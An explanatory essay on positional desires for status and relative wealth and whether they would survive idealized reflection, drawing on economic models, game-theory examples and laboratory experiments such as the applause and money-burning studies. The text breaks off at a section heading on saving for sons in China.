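# Desires for status and relative wealth under idealized reflection

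## What is a desire for rank, and what does it mean to reflect on it ideally?

A desire for rank, or positional desire, is a desire about how one stands compared with other people. For example, a woman may want to earn more than her brother-in-law, rather than a fixed amount such as $60,000. If he gets a raise, she may no longer have what she wants, even though her own pay hasn't changed. People have positional desires about esteem, power, wealth, school grades and lawns. In *Relative Preferences*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams traces the study of these desires back to Adam Smith, who held that people seek riches chiefly because of how others regard the rich. Twentieth-century economists mostly set the subject aside and built their models around buyers who care only about their own consumption.

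Many philosophers separate what a person happens to want from what she would want after idealized reflection, an imagined process in which she learns the facts, reasons without error and has time to revise her desires. The purpose is to find out what she really values. Desires for rank complicate this exercise. They often look like wants that a clear-headed person would drop, and if she keeps them, her considered wishes may clash with other people's. Two neighbors who each want to be richer than the other cannot both get their wish, even if both become richer than they are now.

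### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), coined the term "positional goods" for things such as a Rembrandt or an elite private education, which new technology cannot make plentiful as it has flushing toilets and good food. He never gave a short definition, but he came closest when he described the "positional economy" as all goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that crowding spoils. From this passage and Hirsch's examples, Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs the concept as scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. The word "positional" refers to how people get these goods. If two houses come up for sale in a lovely spot, the two buyers who can pay most will get them,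 so access depends on one's position in the income distribution.

Later definitions of the term put more emphasis on comparison. The economist Robert Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, calls a good positional when its usefulness depends on how it compares with others in the same category; a nice suit, for example, is one that looks good beside other people's suits. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift use the term for goods whose value to their owners depends on the owners' place in the distribution. Here, a positional good is one whose worth to its holder depends on how much of it others have, or one that consists in holding a certain place.

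Hirsch's older sense is still useful because it identifies a kind of conflict that does not depend on wanting rank. A woman who wants a house by the sea only because she likes to swim still has to outbid the other swimmers. Tyssedal considers it one of Hirsch's central insights that people who care nothing for status can fall into wasteful competition if they want things that nobody can make more of. So even if reflection removed every desire for rank, seaside houses would still be scarce and people could still compete for them.

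In *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, Cass (2023) classes some positional goods, in the wider sense, as only "position-sensitive". A university degree helps its holder get a job, but it helps less as more people get degrees. In Tyssedal's example, ten people compete for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most schooling. If all ten study for two more years, the same three get the jobs. But the link between relative schooling and good work depends on hiring, which can change. Employers could disregard qualifications that the job does not need, or the economy could grow and offer more attractive jobs. Cass makes a similar point about wealth, which carried a stigma in Maoist China.

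Other goods are "position-defined", such as Cass's example of first place in a race. Coming first just is finishing ahead of the others. An organizer who gave the gold medal by lottery, or gave one to every runner, would be replacing the good with something else rather than spreading it more widely. Ties don't help much either, because two runners who tie for first both get a medal but neither has beaten everybody, which is presumably what many competitors want. An applicant's wish to be better educated than her rivals could fade if employers changed their habits, but no change in habits would let two runners each finish alone in front.

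### Status, relative wealth, and wanting things for their own sake

Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others. Psychologists call it prestige when it comes from esteem, as with a surgeon whom colleagues consult about hard cases, and dominance when it comes from fear, as with a bully to whom other children give up their seats on the bus.

Cass uses "status" more narrowly, for a rank that an institution assigns, such as professor, black belt or citizen. Status in this sense is position-defined too, and Cass quotes the philosopher John Rawls's point that anyone seeking a higher status in effect supports a scheme that gives others a lower one. But equality is also a standing. All citizens can be equal citizens at the same time, and on Cass's account a film star's fame does not take that away from the rest. Everyone's wish to be nobody's inferior could therefore be satisfied together,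 unlike the wish to be somebody's superior.

Relative wealth is a person's wealth compared with that of the people she compares herself with, who are usually close at hand. Frank gives the example of a 1978 Chevy Nova, which is a sign of success in Havana but not among film producers in Bel Air. He also quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that beggars envy other beggars who earn more, not millionaires. Relative wealth differs from rank in wealth because it depends on the size of the gap as well as the order. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, following the philosopher Tammy Harel Ben Shahar, gives cases where only the order matters and cases where the gap matters too. A candidate who comes second for a single job is no better off for having lost narrowly, but in the housing market it matters a great deal to a buyer how much more than her the others can spend.

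A desire is instrumental when a person wants something for what it brings, and final when she wants it for its own sake. A job candidate may want a better suit than the other candidates have because it would help her get the job. If she learned that the interview would be by telephone, she would stop caring about suits. A runner who wants to beat her sister in a village race, with no prize and nobody watching, seems to want to beat her sister for its own sake. McAdams thinks that people sometimes seek relative position as an end in itself. The two kinds of desire are hard to tell apart in practice. *The status struggle* (2008), a paper on consumer societies, reviews an American debate over why people buy what they buy and concludes that attempts to judge status competition by its motives fail because status motives are hard to separate from others.

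The evolutionary history of the desire for rank also does not settle whether people want rank as a means or as an end. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that natural selection favored people who cared about their relative holdings, since even in severe famines there was some food and those with relatively more got it. If so, selection favored the desire because rank was a means to food, but it would not follow that anyone alive today wants rank as a precaution against famine. People may now want it for its own sake.

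### The arithmetic of conflict

Number the places in a group from 1 at the top to n at the bottom. Whoever holds them, the places add up to

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2.

In a group of five, the ranks sum to 15. If the person in fourth place climbs to first, she gains three places and the three people she passes lose one each. Ties don't change the sum, because two people who tie for first share places 1 and 2 and each have a rank of 1.5. So one person can rise only if someone else falls, and economic growth doesn't change this.

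The total satisfaction people get from rank can vary even when the number of places is fixed, though writers on the subject often conflate the two. Drissen describes Ana and Ben, who both seek the leadership of a political party. Ana has wanted the post all her life and Ben wants it less, so her victory adds more satisfaction than his defeat takes away. On Drissen's account, only pure rank, considered apart from everything else that comes with a high place, is strictly zero-sum. Real contests are better described as "win-lose": one party can gain only if another loses, but the amounts need not match. When members of a group care about rank to different degrees, some orderings will serve the group better than others. This leaves some room for accommodation, but not between two people who will each settle only for first place.

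Whether everyone's desire for rank can be satisfied also depends on which place people want. McAdams distinguishes the desire to be first, to lead by as much as possible, to avoid being last, to be as far above the bottom as possible, to be at least average, and to fall as little below the average as possible. Only one person can be alone in first place, and the desire for the widest lead may have no limit until one person has everything and the others nothing. If people want only to avoid last place, a strict ranking disappoints just one of them. Everyone can be at least average if all are equal.

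Relative wealth is less strict than rank, and a simple formula brings out why. Suppose that a person's well-being is

u = c − γC,

where c is her own consumption, C is the average consumption in her group, and γ (gamma) is a number that measures how much the average bothers her. Give everyone one more unit. Her own consumption rises by 1, the average rises by 1, and her well-being rises by 1 − γ. As long as γ is below 1, everyone is better off, though by less than they would be if they took no notice of one another. At γ = 1 the extra unit does nothing for anybody, and above 1 it does harm.

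The same formula can be written as u = (1 − γ)c + γ(c − C). One part of well-being comes from what a person has, and the other from how far she is above or below the average. Economists call γ the degree of positionality, which is the share of the benefit of an extra unit that comes from having more than others. The differences c − C always add up to zero across the group, just as gains and losses in rank do. The group's total well-being can therefore grow only because people also care about how much they have in absolute terms.

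If one person in a group of ten gets the extra unit and γ is 0.4, the average rises by 0.1. She gains 0.96 and each of the other nine loses 0.04, so the group gains 0.6 in total. Because she gains nearly the whole unit, she has a strong reason to work for it.

The way growth is shared also matters, because the poorest can lose on this formula even if all incomes rise by the same percentage. With γ at 0.4 and average consumption at 100, a person who consumes 30 has a well-being of −10. If everyone's consumption rises by ten percent, she consumes 33, the average is 110, and her well-being falls to −11. The negative sign means nothing in itself, but the fall means she is worse off. McAdams reports a related claim by the economist Gary Becker that a proportional increase in all incomes might improve nobody's welfare if people want relative income strongly enough. This is clear for people who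 care only about the ratio of their income to that of others, because the ratio does not change.

The size of γ in real people is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence is weaker than it looks. Frank asks his audience to choose between a world in which they earn $110,000 and others earn $200,000, and a world in which they earn $100,000 and others earn $85,000. He says a substantial proportion choose the second. This would surprise an economist who assumes that γ is zero, but on the formula above anyone with a γ over about 0.09 would make that choice, so a mild concern with relative income is enough to explain it.

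Frank uses another pair of choices to argue that people care more about relative standing in some things than in others. Most people would choose a house of 3,000 square feet where others have 2,000 over a house of 4,000 where others have 6,000. Most would also choose four weeks of vacation where others have six over two weeks where others have one. Frank concludes that housing is a positional good and vacation time a nonpositional one. He may well be right, but the two choices are not evenly matched, since choosing the higher-ranked option means giving up a quarter of the house but half of the vacation. On the same formula, a person picks the smaller house if her γ is above 0.25 and the longer vacation if it is below 0.4, so someone with a γ of 0.3 for both goods would make the same choices as the majority.

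### Contests that leave everyone worse off

Conflict over rank would do less harm if people merely swapped places, without spending effort on trying to move up. For example, two equally able colleagues, Lena and Tom, want to outdo each other. Each can work moderately or put in extra hours. The table shows the value of each outcome to each of them, with Lena's listed first.

| | Tom works moderately | Tom works extra |
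|---|---|---|
| Lena works moderately | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lena works extra | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Tom works moderately, Lena gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by working extra. If he works extra, she gets 1 by working moderately and 2 by working extra. Working extra is better for her either way, and Tom is in the same situation, so both work extra and get 2, though both would have gotten 3 by working moderately. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to work moderately would not be enough to prevent it, because each would do better by breaking the promise.

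Getting ahead adds 2, falling behind subtracts 2, and working the extra hours subtracts 1. The gain and loss of place cancel, leaving only the loss from the extra hours. The outcome therefore depends on how much Lena and Tom want to be ahead. If being ahead were worth less than 1 to each of them, neither would work the extra hours, and they would stay at (3,3) without any agreement. So whether people would still want rank after reflection, and how much, would affect how they live.

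Frank's example is the job interview. When some candidates wear expensive custom-tailored suits, the others become less likely to impress, so they buy better suits too. In the end all have spent more, and each has the same chance of the job as before. An externality, in economics, is an effect of one person's choice on others that the person choosing does not take into account, as when a factory pollutes a river. Frank speaks of a positional externality when new purchases change the setting in which people judge a positional good that somebody already owns, as when the first tailored suits make the other candidates' suits look worse without otherwise changing them.

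He argues that people run such races less out of envy than because much of what they have good reason to want goes to those who spend more than others. American parents who want a school of average quality have to buy a house of roughly average price in their community, and must keep up as that price rises, whether or not they care how their house compares. In the terms used above, their desire to keep up is instrumental.

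Concern with relative standing doesn't always produce a race, either. Frank compares the contest to one between two rival nations that divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. If each cared equally about its relative position in both, the advantage of being better armed would be offset by the disadvantage of falling behind in consumption, and there would be no arms race. Waste arises because people compare themselves more in some things than in others, and shift resources toward the things they compare more. McAdams suggests that leisure and safety are likely to lose out, since neighbors seldom see them. He adds that the competition is good for society in certain narrow cases. If Lena and Tom had been looking for a vaccine, their extra hours might have benefited everyone else.

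### Three kinds of idealized reflection

Of the several philosophical accounts of ideal reflection, three matter most for desires of this kind. On a full-information account, a person's real values are what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned about them without error. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton gave well-known versions. In reflective equilibrium, a term that comes from Rawls, a person revises her general principles or her judgments about particular cases until they fit together, and she doesn't need to know all the facts to do so. Collective extrapolation looks for the wishes that many people would share if they knew more and thought better. One example is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a guide for a powerful AI.

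Lena's wish to outdo Tom would fare differently under each of these accounts. If she has the wish only because she believes a promotion will win her father's admiration, and it won't, full information would remove the wish. If she wants to be ahead of Tom for its own sake, it is much less clear which fact could change her mind. To reach reflective equilibrium, she would have to reconcile the wish with her other beliefs, for instance that Tom matters as much as she does, and she might be able to. Under collective extrapolation, her wish would be considered together with Tom's, and the sum of their ranks would be the same however well informed they were.

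Would any desires for rank survive such reflection, and if so, which ones, and in whom? If some do, could people who, after reflection, still want to rank above one another agree on what they want?

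## Do people want rank for its own sake or for what it brings?

How likely a desire for rank is to survive reflection depends a good deal on whether people want rank for its own sake or for what it brings. The origins of the desire can't settle this, but they show how people could come to want for its own sake something that was once only useful.

### How a means can become an end

A desire for rank for its own sake could evolve because of what rank brings. Suppose a forager's children are more likely to survive a famine if she has high rank in her group. She could seek rank for the sake of food, but the next famine may be ten years away, and she can't calculate how much safer each step up would make her children. A neighbor who simply enjoys being listened to works at her standing every day, because she is rewarded every day. If rank does bring food, more of the neighbor's children survive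 than if she didn't care about rank, and they inherit some of her enjoyment. After enough generations, most people in the group enjoy rank directly, even when food is plentiful, much as people want sex when they don't want children.

Frank points out that natural selection favors traits that help an animal leave more descendants than others do. That alone doesn't explain why an animal would care about comparisons, since a squirrel that gathers every nut it can find may outbreed lazier squirrels without ever looking at their stores. Caring about rank helps an animal when something is distributed by rank, as food is in the famines Frank describes.

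Economists who model evolution have proposed two further uses for comparing oneself with others, neither of which requires that higher-ranked people get more food. The first is that comparison provides information. A hunter who brings home two birds can't tell from that alone whether he has done well. If his neighbors bring home six, there is more game about than he found, and dissatisfaction would send him out again. The second is that comparison keeps people motivated if contentment can vary only so much. On a fixed scale suited to lean years, people would reach full contentment in a good year and stop trying. A scale that shifts with what the neighbors have keeps motivating them in both lean and good years.

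People could also learn to want rank for its own sake within one lifetime. A child who gets praise together with attention and treats may come to like praise without the treats, just as a miser who once wanted money for what it would buy comes to want the money itself. If natural selection built in the desire for rank, it should appear nearly everywhere, even in people whom rank has never helped, whereas a learned desire should vary with what people's surroundings have rewarded.

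### What rank has brought

Prestige and dominance bring benefits in different ways. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland 2015), drawing on Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001) among others, describes prestige as one side of an exchange. People defer to someone who seems able and willing to help them, or from whom they hope to learn. A man who has to give a speech may defer to a colleague who speaks well, and she becomes more inclined to help him with it. Dominance involves no such exchange. Either can bring a larger share of what is scarce, but a person keeps prestige only as long as others think her useful, so people who want prestige have a reason to be generous. In laboratory games, players who gave more to a common fund earned more respect from the others, and players gave more when the others could see it.

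If the desire arose in the way described above, high standing should go with more children in societies without factories or modern contraception. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, pooled 288 results to test this. The effect of a man's status on his reproductive success did not differ significantly between foragers, gardeners, herders and farmers, or between measures of status. According to von Rueden and Jaeggi, the traits that help men gain status raise the number of their children more than they improve the children's well-being. UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Anthropologists Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility* summarizes an explanation from another study, by von Rueden, Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan. High standing lets a man marry a younger wife and recruit more allies for conflicts and food production,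 and each of these leads to more surviving children.

These studies are about men, and they measure status rather than the desire for it. A skilled hunter might have high standing and many children without caring about his standing. The studies therefore support the claim that rank helped men have more children, but it remains an inference that selection produced a direct desire for rank as a result.

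### Paying for applause

One way to test whether people want status for its own sake is to offer them a distinction that brings no other benefit and see whether they will give something up for it. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, in *Status as a Valued Resource*, tried this with 80 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. Each player in a group of four started with 30 cards and sent as many as she liked to the experimenter, who mixed the four players' cards and drew one. The player who had sent that card entered a lottery for $20. Her remaining cards went into the lottery with enough blanks to make 30, so a player who reached the lottery after sending 20 cards had only a one-in-three chance of winning the money.

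Of the students, 44 played the game as described. For the other 36, the experimenters also announced who won the first draw and encouraged the rest of the group to congratulate the winner. The table gives the average number of cards players sent.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without applause | 16.68 | 15.31 | 16.09 |
| With applause | 19.70 | 15.25 | 17.72 |

The overall difference is statistically significant, though only just. It is also small in money. If a player sends x cards and the other three send S cards between them, her expected winnings in dollars are

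20 × x/(x + S) × (30 − x)/30.

When the other three each send 17.72 cards, the average in the applause group, a student does best by sending about 13, which gives her an expected $2.23. Sending 17.72 gives her $2.05, about 18 cents less. Students who played without applause also sent too many cards, and by the same calculation lost about 9 cents each. The applause therefore cost students in the applause group roughly another 9 cents each.

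The whole increase came from the men. Huberman and colleagues could not tell whether the women cared less about status or just liked this marker of it less. One of the four women who won the first draw wrote that she had been a bit embarrassed.

Huberman and colleagues conclude that people pursue status for its own sake. The students went their separate ways after the game, so applause could do nothing for their reputations, and 42 percent of those who played for applause described a trade-off between the money and recognition from their peers. This is fairly good evidence that the students weren't seeking some later advantage. It is weaker evidence that they wanted rank, because a student might enjoy applause as a friendly gesture even if everyone else got it too. A third version of the game in which all four players were applauded could have shown whether students would pay extra to be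 the only one.

In 2004 the same researchers published a comparison of five countries. Anderson and colleagues report that people in all five gave up money for applause, but that the amount varied by country. One would expect this if people everywhere have a desire for applause but upbringing makes it stronger or weaker.

### Choosing to be ahead

In 1998, the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two worlds, as Frank does with his audiences, for many kinds of goods. One choice might be between earning $50,000 where others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earn $200,000. Under the formula u = c − γC, a person will choose the lower income if her γ is above about 0.29. Anderson and colleagues report that respondents cared most about being ahead in attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor, and least about being ahead in vacation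 time.

Anderson and colleagues take this pattern to show that people want status, since the goods at the top of the list are the ones that earn it. But being ahead in those goods is also useful. A person competes for partners with her looks and for jobs with her intelligence, and an employee whose supervisor praises everyone equally is no closer to promotion. By contrast, people can enjoy a week at the beach without outdoing anyone. So respondents who wanted rank only as a means would have answered in much the same way. Telling respondents that prices are the same in both worlds would not do much to rule this out, because a person who earns half of what her neighbors earn can still expect to lose the best houses to them, and respondents may have that in mind.

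The questions also don't separate a wish to be ahead from a dislike of being behind, because the respondent in the example is either twice as rich as others or half as rich. Adding an option in which everyone earns $50,000 would help. Someone who only minds being behind would like it as much as the world where she earns $50,000 and others earn $25,000, while someone who wants to be ahead would like it less.

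*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects such surveys altogether, arguing that answers depend on how the survey is built and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices favor real income over relative income. Some evidence from actual wages points the other way. Frank argued in 1985 that firms pay their most productive workers less than they contribute and their least productive workers more, and that the best workers accept this because they would lose their place at the top if they moved to a better firm. If he is right, these workers give up wages for rank. But firms may have other reasons for flat pay scales, and top workers may value their influence in the firm as well as their rank.

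A survey of 1,500 office workers illustrates the same difficulty. Seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a better job title, and some file clerks liked the sound of "data storage specialist". Those who preferred the title may have wanted it for its own sake or for what it could bring. Most of the workers believed that other people judged them by their titles, and someone who is judged well may get a better job.

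### Paying to make others poorer

Anonymous experiments remove the audience, and with it most of the practical uses of rank. Zizzo and Oswald's *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001) put 116 people, most of them students, into groups of four at Warwick University. Screens kept the players from seeing one another. They bet at fair odds for ten rounds. Each round, the two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet got 130 units of play money and the other two got 100. The favored pair then got a gift of 500 more. By then the favored players had about £11 each on average and the others about £6.

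Each player could then destroy, or "burn", the others' money by giving up some of her own. The price varied between sessions from 2 to 25 pence per pound burned. Nobody could gain money by burning, yet 62.5 percent of the players burned some, and players lost on average 48.7 percent of their earnings to burning. The experimenters had expected a price of 25 pence to stop it. At that price players burned less, but about as many of them burned as before, and they spent on average nearly 15 percent of their own earnings.

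A player who cares about her rank in wealth has a reason to burn richer players' money, since doing so can drop them below her. But most of the burners' choices suggest other motives. The poorer players burned much more of the money that others had received as a gift than of the money others had won by betting. They burned nearly all of each extra unit of gift money. If they had cared only about rank, the origin of the money would have made no difference, since a pound from a gift puts its owner just as far ahead as a pound from a bet.

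The favored players behaved differently, and some of them burned the money of players who had less than they did. This behavior comes closest to a wish to be further ahead, and about 15 percent of the favored burners targeted the poorer pair at least as much as they targeted each other. But Zizzo and Oswald think the favored players expected to be burned and were retaliating in advance. One wrote "So I fried them first" in a questionnaire, explaining that he was sure the rest would "fry" him.

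*Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo 2000) reports a further set of experiments. In one version, only one randomly chosen player's decisions were carried out, so retaliating in advance made no sense. Across the whole set, 80 percent of those who burned or redistributed money were "rank egalitarian", meaning they took at least as much from the richest player as from the next richest, and so on down. People still disagreed about what was fair, since players who had missed out on gifts targeted gift money, while those who had received gifts targeted money that others had earned at least as much.

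*Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) describes a game in which people paid both to lower and to raise other players' incomes, even though there was no cooperation to reward or encourage. How often they did so, and by how much, depended strongly on how unequal the incomes were. Dislike of inequality would explain why someone pays to raise another player's income, but a desire to stay ahead would not. Money-burning experiments therefore show that people will pay to change how they compare with others even when nobody is watching, but they provide much less evidence about whether people want to be on top.

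### Is status a fundamental motive?

Anderson and colleagues define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, and they reviewed research from several fields to find out whether the desire for it is "fundamental". They set four criteria for a fundamental motive. Satisfying it must affect people's long-term well-being and health, not only their mood. It must drive a wide range of thought, feeling and action. It must not derive from another motive. And it must appear in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

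Several findings support the view that people want rank for its own sake. In a set of studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighborhoods, people whose standing was one standard deviation higher were on average 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. When business students moved from school into jobs, those whose standing rose became happier and those whose standing fell became less happy. An analysis of 208 studies found that a hard task raises the stress hormone cortisol far more when others may judge the person's performance than when the person does it in private. In one laboratory study, 88 percent of participants wanted to rank first or second in their group. Among more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, those who felt respected had higher well-being in every region.

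But much of this evidence is about respect, which need not involve rank. The survey of 123 countries measured whether people felt respected and proud of something, and everyone in a village could answer yes. Everyone could strongly want respect for its own sake without wanting to stand above anyone else. The 88 percent who wanted first or second place are better evidence of a desire for rank, though among people in real groups, such as workplaces and sports teams, only 55 percent preferred a place at or near the top.

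The most important criterion for deciding whether people want status for its own sake is that the motive must not derive from another. Anderson and colleagues test this against one rival motive, the need to belong, since some psychologists hold that people seek status in order to be liked. They make a good case that the desire for status doesn't derive from that need. Status predicted well-being even after researchers controlled for how accepted people felt. People also pursue status in ways that make them less likable. For example, they boast, and they avoid asking for help even though asking tends to win affection.

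None of this shows whether people want status for the resources it brings. The review lists the rewards of high standing, including influence over joint decisions and better access to scarce resources, but it doesn't test whether people who already had those things would still care about status. In an experiment that comes closer to testing this, participants imagined meeting someone of very high or very low standing, which made them feel lower or higher by comparison. Those who felt higher reported greater well-being, although their circumstances hadn't changed. They may value standing itself, or imagining high standing may have brought its advantages to mind.

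The review also gives some indirect support to the view that people want status for its own sake. Power, like status, brings scarce resources and influence, yet people differ in whether they want it, and some avoid it. If people wanted status only for those benefits, they would probably want power about as widely. But Anderson and colleagues suggest that status may be more stable than power. If so, status is a better way to get those benefits, which would explain the difference even if people don't want status for its own sake.

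Anderson and colleagues call the desire for ice cream "derivative" because it comes from hunger. But a child who asks for ice cream right after dinner wants it because she likes it, not to relieve hunger, so her desire is close to final in the sense used here. Similarly, even if they had found that the desire for status comes from the need to belong, it would not follow that people want status as a means to belonging.

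### A habit brought into the laboratory

The rival reading of the experiments is that subjects try to win out of a habit that benefits them elsewhere. Teachers, coaches and classmates have long rewarded a student at the University of Pennsylvania for winning, so when an experimenter announces that there will be a winner, she tries to win. One session with strangers isn't long enough to change this. On this reading, she doesn't want rank for its own sake, and her extra cards are a mistake.

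People do bring learned responses to status into experiments. In one experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, a stranger working for the experimenters bumped into male participants and insulted them. Men from the American South became angrier than men from the North, and their cortisol and testosterone rose more. Toughness earns more respect in the South, and a man there who lets an insult pass may lose standing. Men who grew up with that rule seem to follow it even when a stranger insults them in a university building.

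A habit differs from a final desire, though, in what happens when the person notices that it no longer serves its purpose. A man who flips a light switch during a power cut stops once he realizes there is no power, and he doesn't miss flipping it. A retired sailor may know that he no longer earns his living from the sea and still want to be on the water, because he has come to want it for its own sake. The angry Southerner could be like either of them, and we can't tell which from his anger in the laboratory. It would help to know whether he would still mind the insult once he understood that it had no practical consequences.

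Repeating the card game would help to separate the two readings. Students could play it twenty times, each time with new strangers, so that they could see that nothing came of the applause. If they had only been following a habit, the gap between the groups with and without applause should shrink. The group without applause is necessary because players may also learn to send fewer cards as they come to understand the lottery. A lasting gap would make habit a poor explanation, but a shrinking one could also mean that the students had had enough applause, since people tire even of things they like for their own sake.

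Higher stakes would also help. With nine cents at stake, a student might not notice what her habit was costing her, but she would with a prize of $2,000. In the money-burning experiment, the number of people who burned money hardly changed as the price of doing so rose to more than ten times its lowest level. This could reflect a strong desire, but people usually buy less of a thing when it costs more, even if they want it for its own sake, so it could also mean that many players weren't weighing the cost.

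The most direct test of whether people want rank for the resources it brings would be the one that Anderson and colleagues applied to belonging. Researchers would measure people's income, security, friendships and prospects along with their standing, and see whether standing still predicted their well-being and efforts after controlling for the rest. Better still, they could follow people whose rank can no longer bring them a promotion or a raise, such as retired managers with safe pensions. If these retirees still care who defers to them at the golf club, and rank there brings them nothing else they want, it would be hard to explain their concern as a desire for what rank brings. If they lose interest within a few years, they probably wanted rank for what it brought.

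## When would a fully informed person still try to have more than others?

A retired manager who wanted rank only for the promotions it brought would lose interest in it once he saw that no more promotions were coming. But many people who want rank as a means are right about what it brings them, and learning more facts would only confirm it. Someone can have reason to care about what others have without envying them. Suppose Ines never minds other people being richer, but would like good friends, a good job and a husband. If the people she meets treat her better when she is richer than others, she has a reason to try to be richer.

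### One plot by the sea

Some things people want are fixed in supply and go to whoever can pay most. Ines, Omar and Ruth like to swim and want to live by the sea. They have $120,000, $100,000 and $80,000. One seaside plot is auctioned, and each would give everything they have for it. Omar drops out at $100,000, so Ines gets the plot for just over that and has nearly $20,000 left.

The table compares this sale with two others that might have taken place some years later, after people's wealth had grown.

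| | Ines | Omar | Ruth | Buyer | Price (just over) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale now | 12 | 10 | 8 | Ines | 10 |
| Everyone's wealth triples | 36 | 30 | 24 | Ines | 30 |
| Ines's triples, Omar's grows tenfold | 36 | 100 | 8 | Omar | 36 |

If everyone's wealth triples, Ines still gets the plot and only the price changes. If hers triples while Omar's grows tenfold, she loses the plot. She may still be better off overall, since she has 36 to spend on other things, but Omar's gain has deprived her of something she wanted.

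Omar's wealth matters to Ines even when she is ahead. If she has 36 and Omar has 30, she has 6 left after the sale. If he still had only 10, she would have to outbid only Ruth, who has 24, and would have 12 left. But if he moved to the mountains and gave up swimming, she would have no reason to care how rich he was. Full information changes none of this, because if she knew exactly what Omar had and planned to bid, she would only know more exactly how much she had to earn.

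### Things that nobody sells

Postlewaite (1997), in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, distinguishes competition for scarce houses from a different source of concern with rank. A house buyer needs to know only the price, not what her neighbors have. If there were markets for everything people want, the outcome would be Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. When Ines and Omar both work longer hours to outbid each other for a house, the seller gets the extra money. They may regret competing, but their work isn't simply wasted.

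Many things that people want have no price. Postlewaite's examples include invitations to the White House, seats on the boards of charities, and assigned seats in churches and synagogues. A large donation may help someone get these, but nobody can simply buy them. Marriage is the most important example. Rich people often have more choice of whom to marry, and how much more depends on how rich the other candidates are. Without a price to go by, someone has to compare her wealth with her competitors' to judge whether she has enough.

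### A model in which nobody cares about rank

*Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1991) models marriage and saving among people who care about what they and their children consume and whom they marry, but not about rank. In the simplest version, all fathers start with the same wealth, and each decides how much to consume and how much to leave to his son. A married couple shares its consumption, so women prefer richer husbands. Women differ in some ability that nobody can buy, and men prefer women who have more of it. As a result, the richest son marries the woman with the most ability, the next richest marries the woman with the next most, and so on.

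Postlewaite (2010), in *Social Norms and Preferences*, gives the mathematics in a convenient form. Let Y be what the father has, s what he saves for his son, and A what each unit saved is worth by the time the son consumes it. The function u gives the well-being that comes from consumption, and β is the weight the father gives to his son's well-being. F(s) is the share of sons who inherit s or less, so it gives the son's place among the other sons, and therefore the ability of the woman he marries, on a scale from 0 to 1. The father chooses s to maximize

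u(Y − s) + β[u(As) + F(s)].

At the best choice,

u′(Y − s) = βA·u′(As) + βF′(s).

The left side is what the father loses by saving one more unit. The first term on the right is what his son gains by consuming more, and the last term is what his son gains by moving ahead of other sons. If wealth didn't affect whom the son married, the last term would disappear and the father would save less.

Suppose, for example, that each father has 100 and that his savings reach his son unchanged. He wants to maximize the product of three numbers: his own consumption, his son's, and a number for the son's wife that runs evenly from 1 for the woman with the least ability to 1.25 for the woman with the most. If sons married by chance, every father would save 50, since an even split makes the product of the two consumptions largest. But if richer sons married more able women, a father who saved 51 while the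 others saved 50 would get his son the most able wife. His product would be 49 × 51 × 1.25, or about 3,124, compared with an average of about 2,813 for the others. The others would respond by saving more too, until no father could gain by saving a different amount.

| Son's wife | Father consumes | Father saves | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least ability (1) | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Middle (1.125) | 33.3 | 66.7 | 2,500 |
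| Most ability (1.25) | 27.6 | 72.4 | 2,500 |

All the products are equal because the fathers started out alike and any of them could have copied any other. If they had all saved 50, the products would have run from 2,500 to 3,125, so none of the fathers would have done worse and nearly all would have done better. Like Lena and Tom with their extra hours, they can't reach that outcome by deciding separately, because each would gain by saving a little more than the rest. The sons and their wives do benefit from the extra saving, since they have more to consume.

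In the version with many generations, families start with different amounts of wealth. Nearly all of them save more than they would if wealth had no effect on marriage, but no family's rank ever changes.

The people in this model know all they need to know and reason without error, but they still try to be richer than one another. Postlewaite describes such cases by distinguishing "deep" preferences from "reduced form" ones. He says his own deep preference is to stay home and watch Oprah Winfrey, but his reduced form preference is to go to work, because his employer pays him only if he does. Similarly, the fathers in the model have no deep preference for rank, but they act as if they did because of how their sons will find wives.

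### Should we treat the concern for rank as derived?

Postlewaite thinks economists should explain the concern for rank in this way where they can, instead of assuming that people want rank for its own sake. One reason is that an economist who may add any desire to her model can explain any behavior, so her explanation rules nothing out. Another is that rank depends on different things in different places. It's hard to believe that natural selection gave people a desire for the most advanced university degrees, but easy to see why they would want degrees where degrees bring good things.

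Deriving the concern for relative wealth also yields predictions. If people buy expensive cars to show possible partners that they are rich, they should spend more on cars in large towns than in small ones, because people in large towns know less about one another's wealth. Newcomers should spend more than established residents for the same reason. Postlewaite had not tested these predictions, and he notes that people who move to large towns may differ in other ways from those who don't.

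He accepts that the evolutionary argument for some inborn concern with rank is compelling. His own argument is about how to build useful models, and it doesn't show that people never want rank for its own sake. He also describes an intermediate possibility, in which parents who want their children to prosper raise them to want to be richer than others. The children then want this as directly as if they had been born wanting it, but the desire could change within a generation if parents found that it no longer helped.

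### Saving for sons in China

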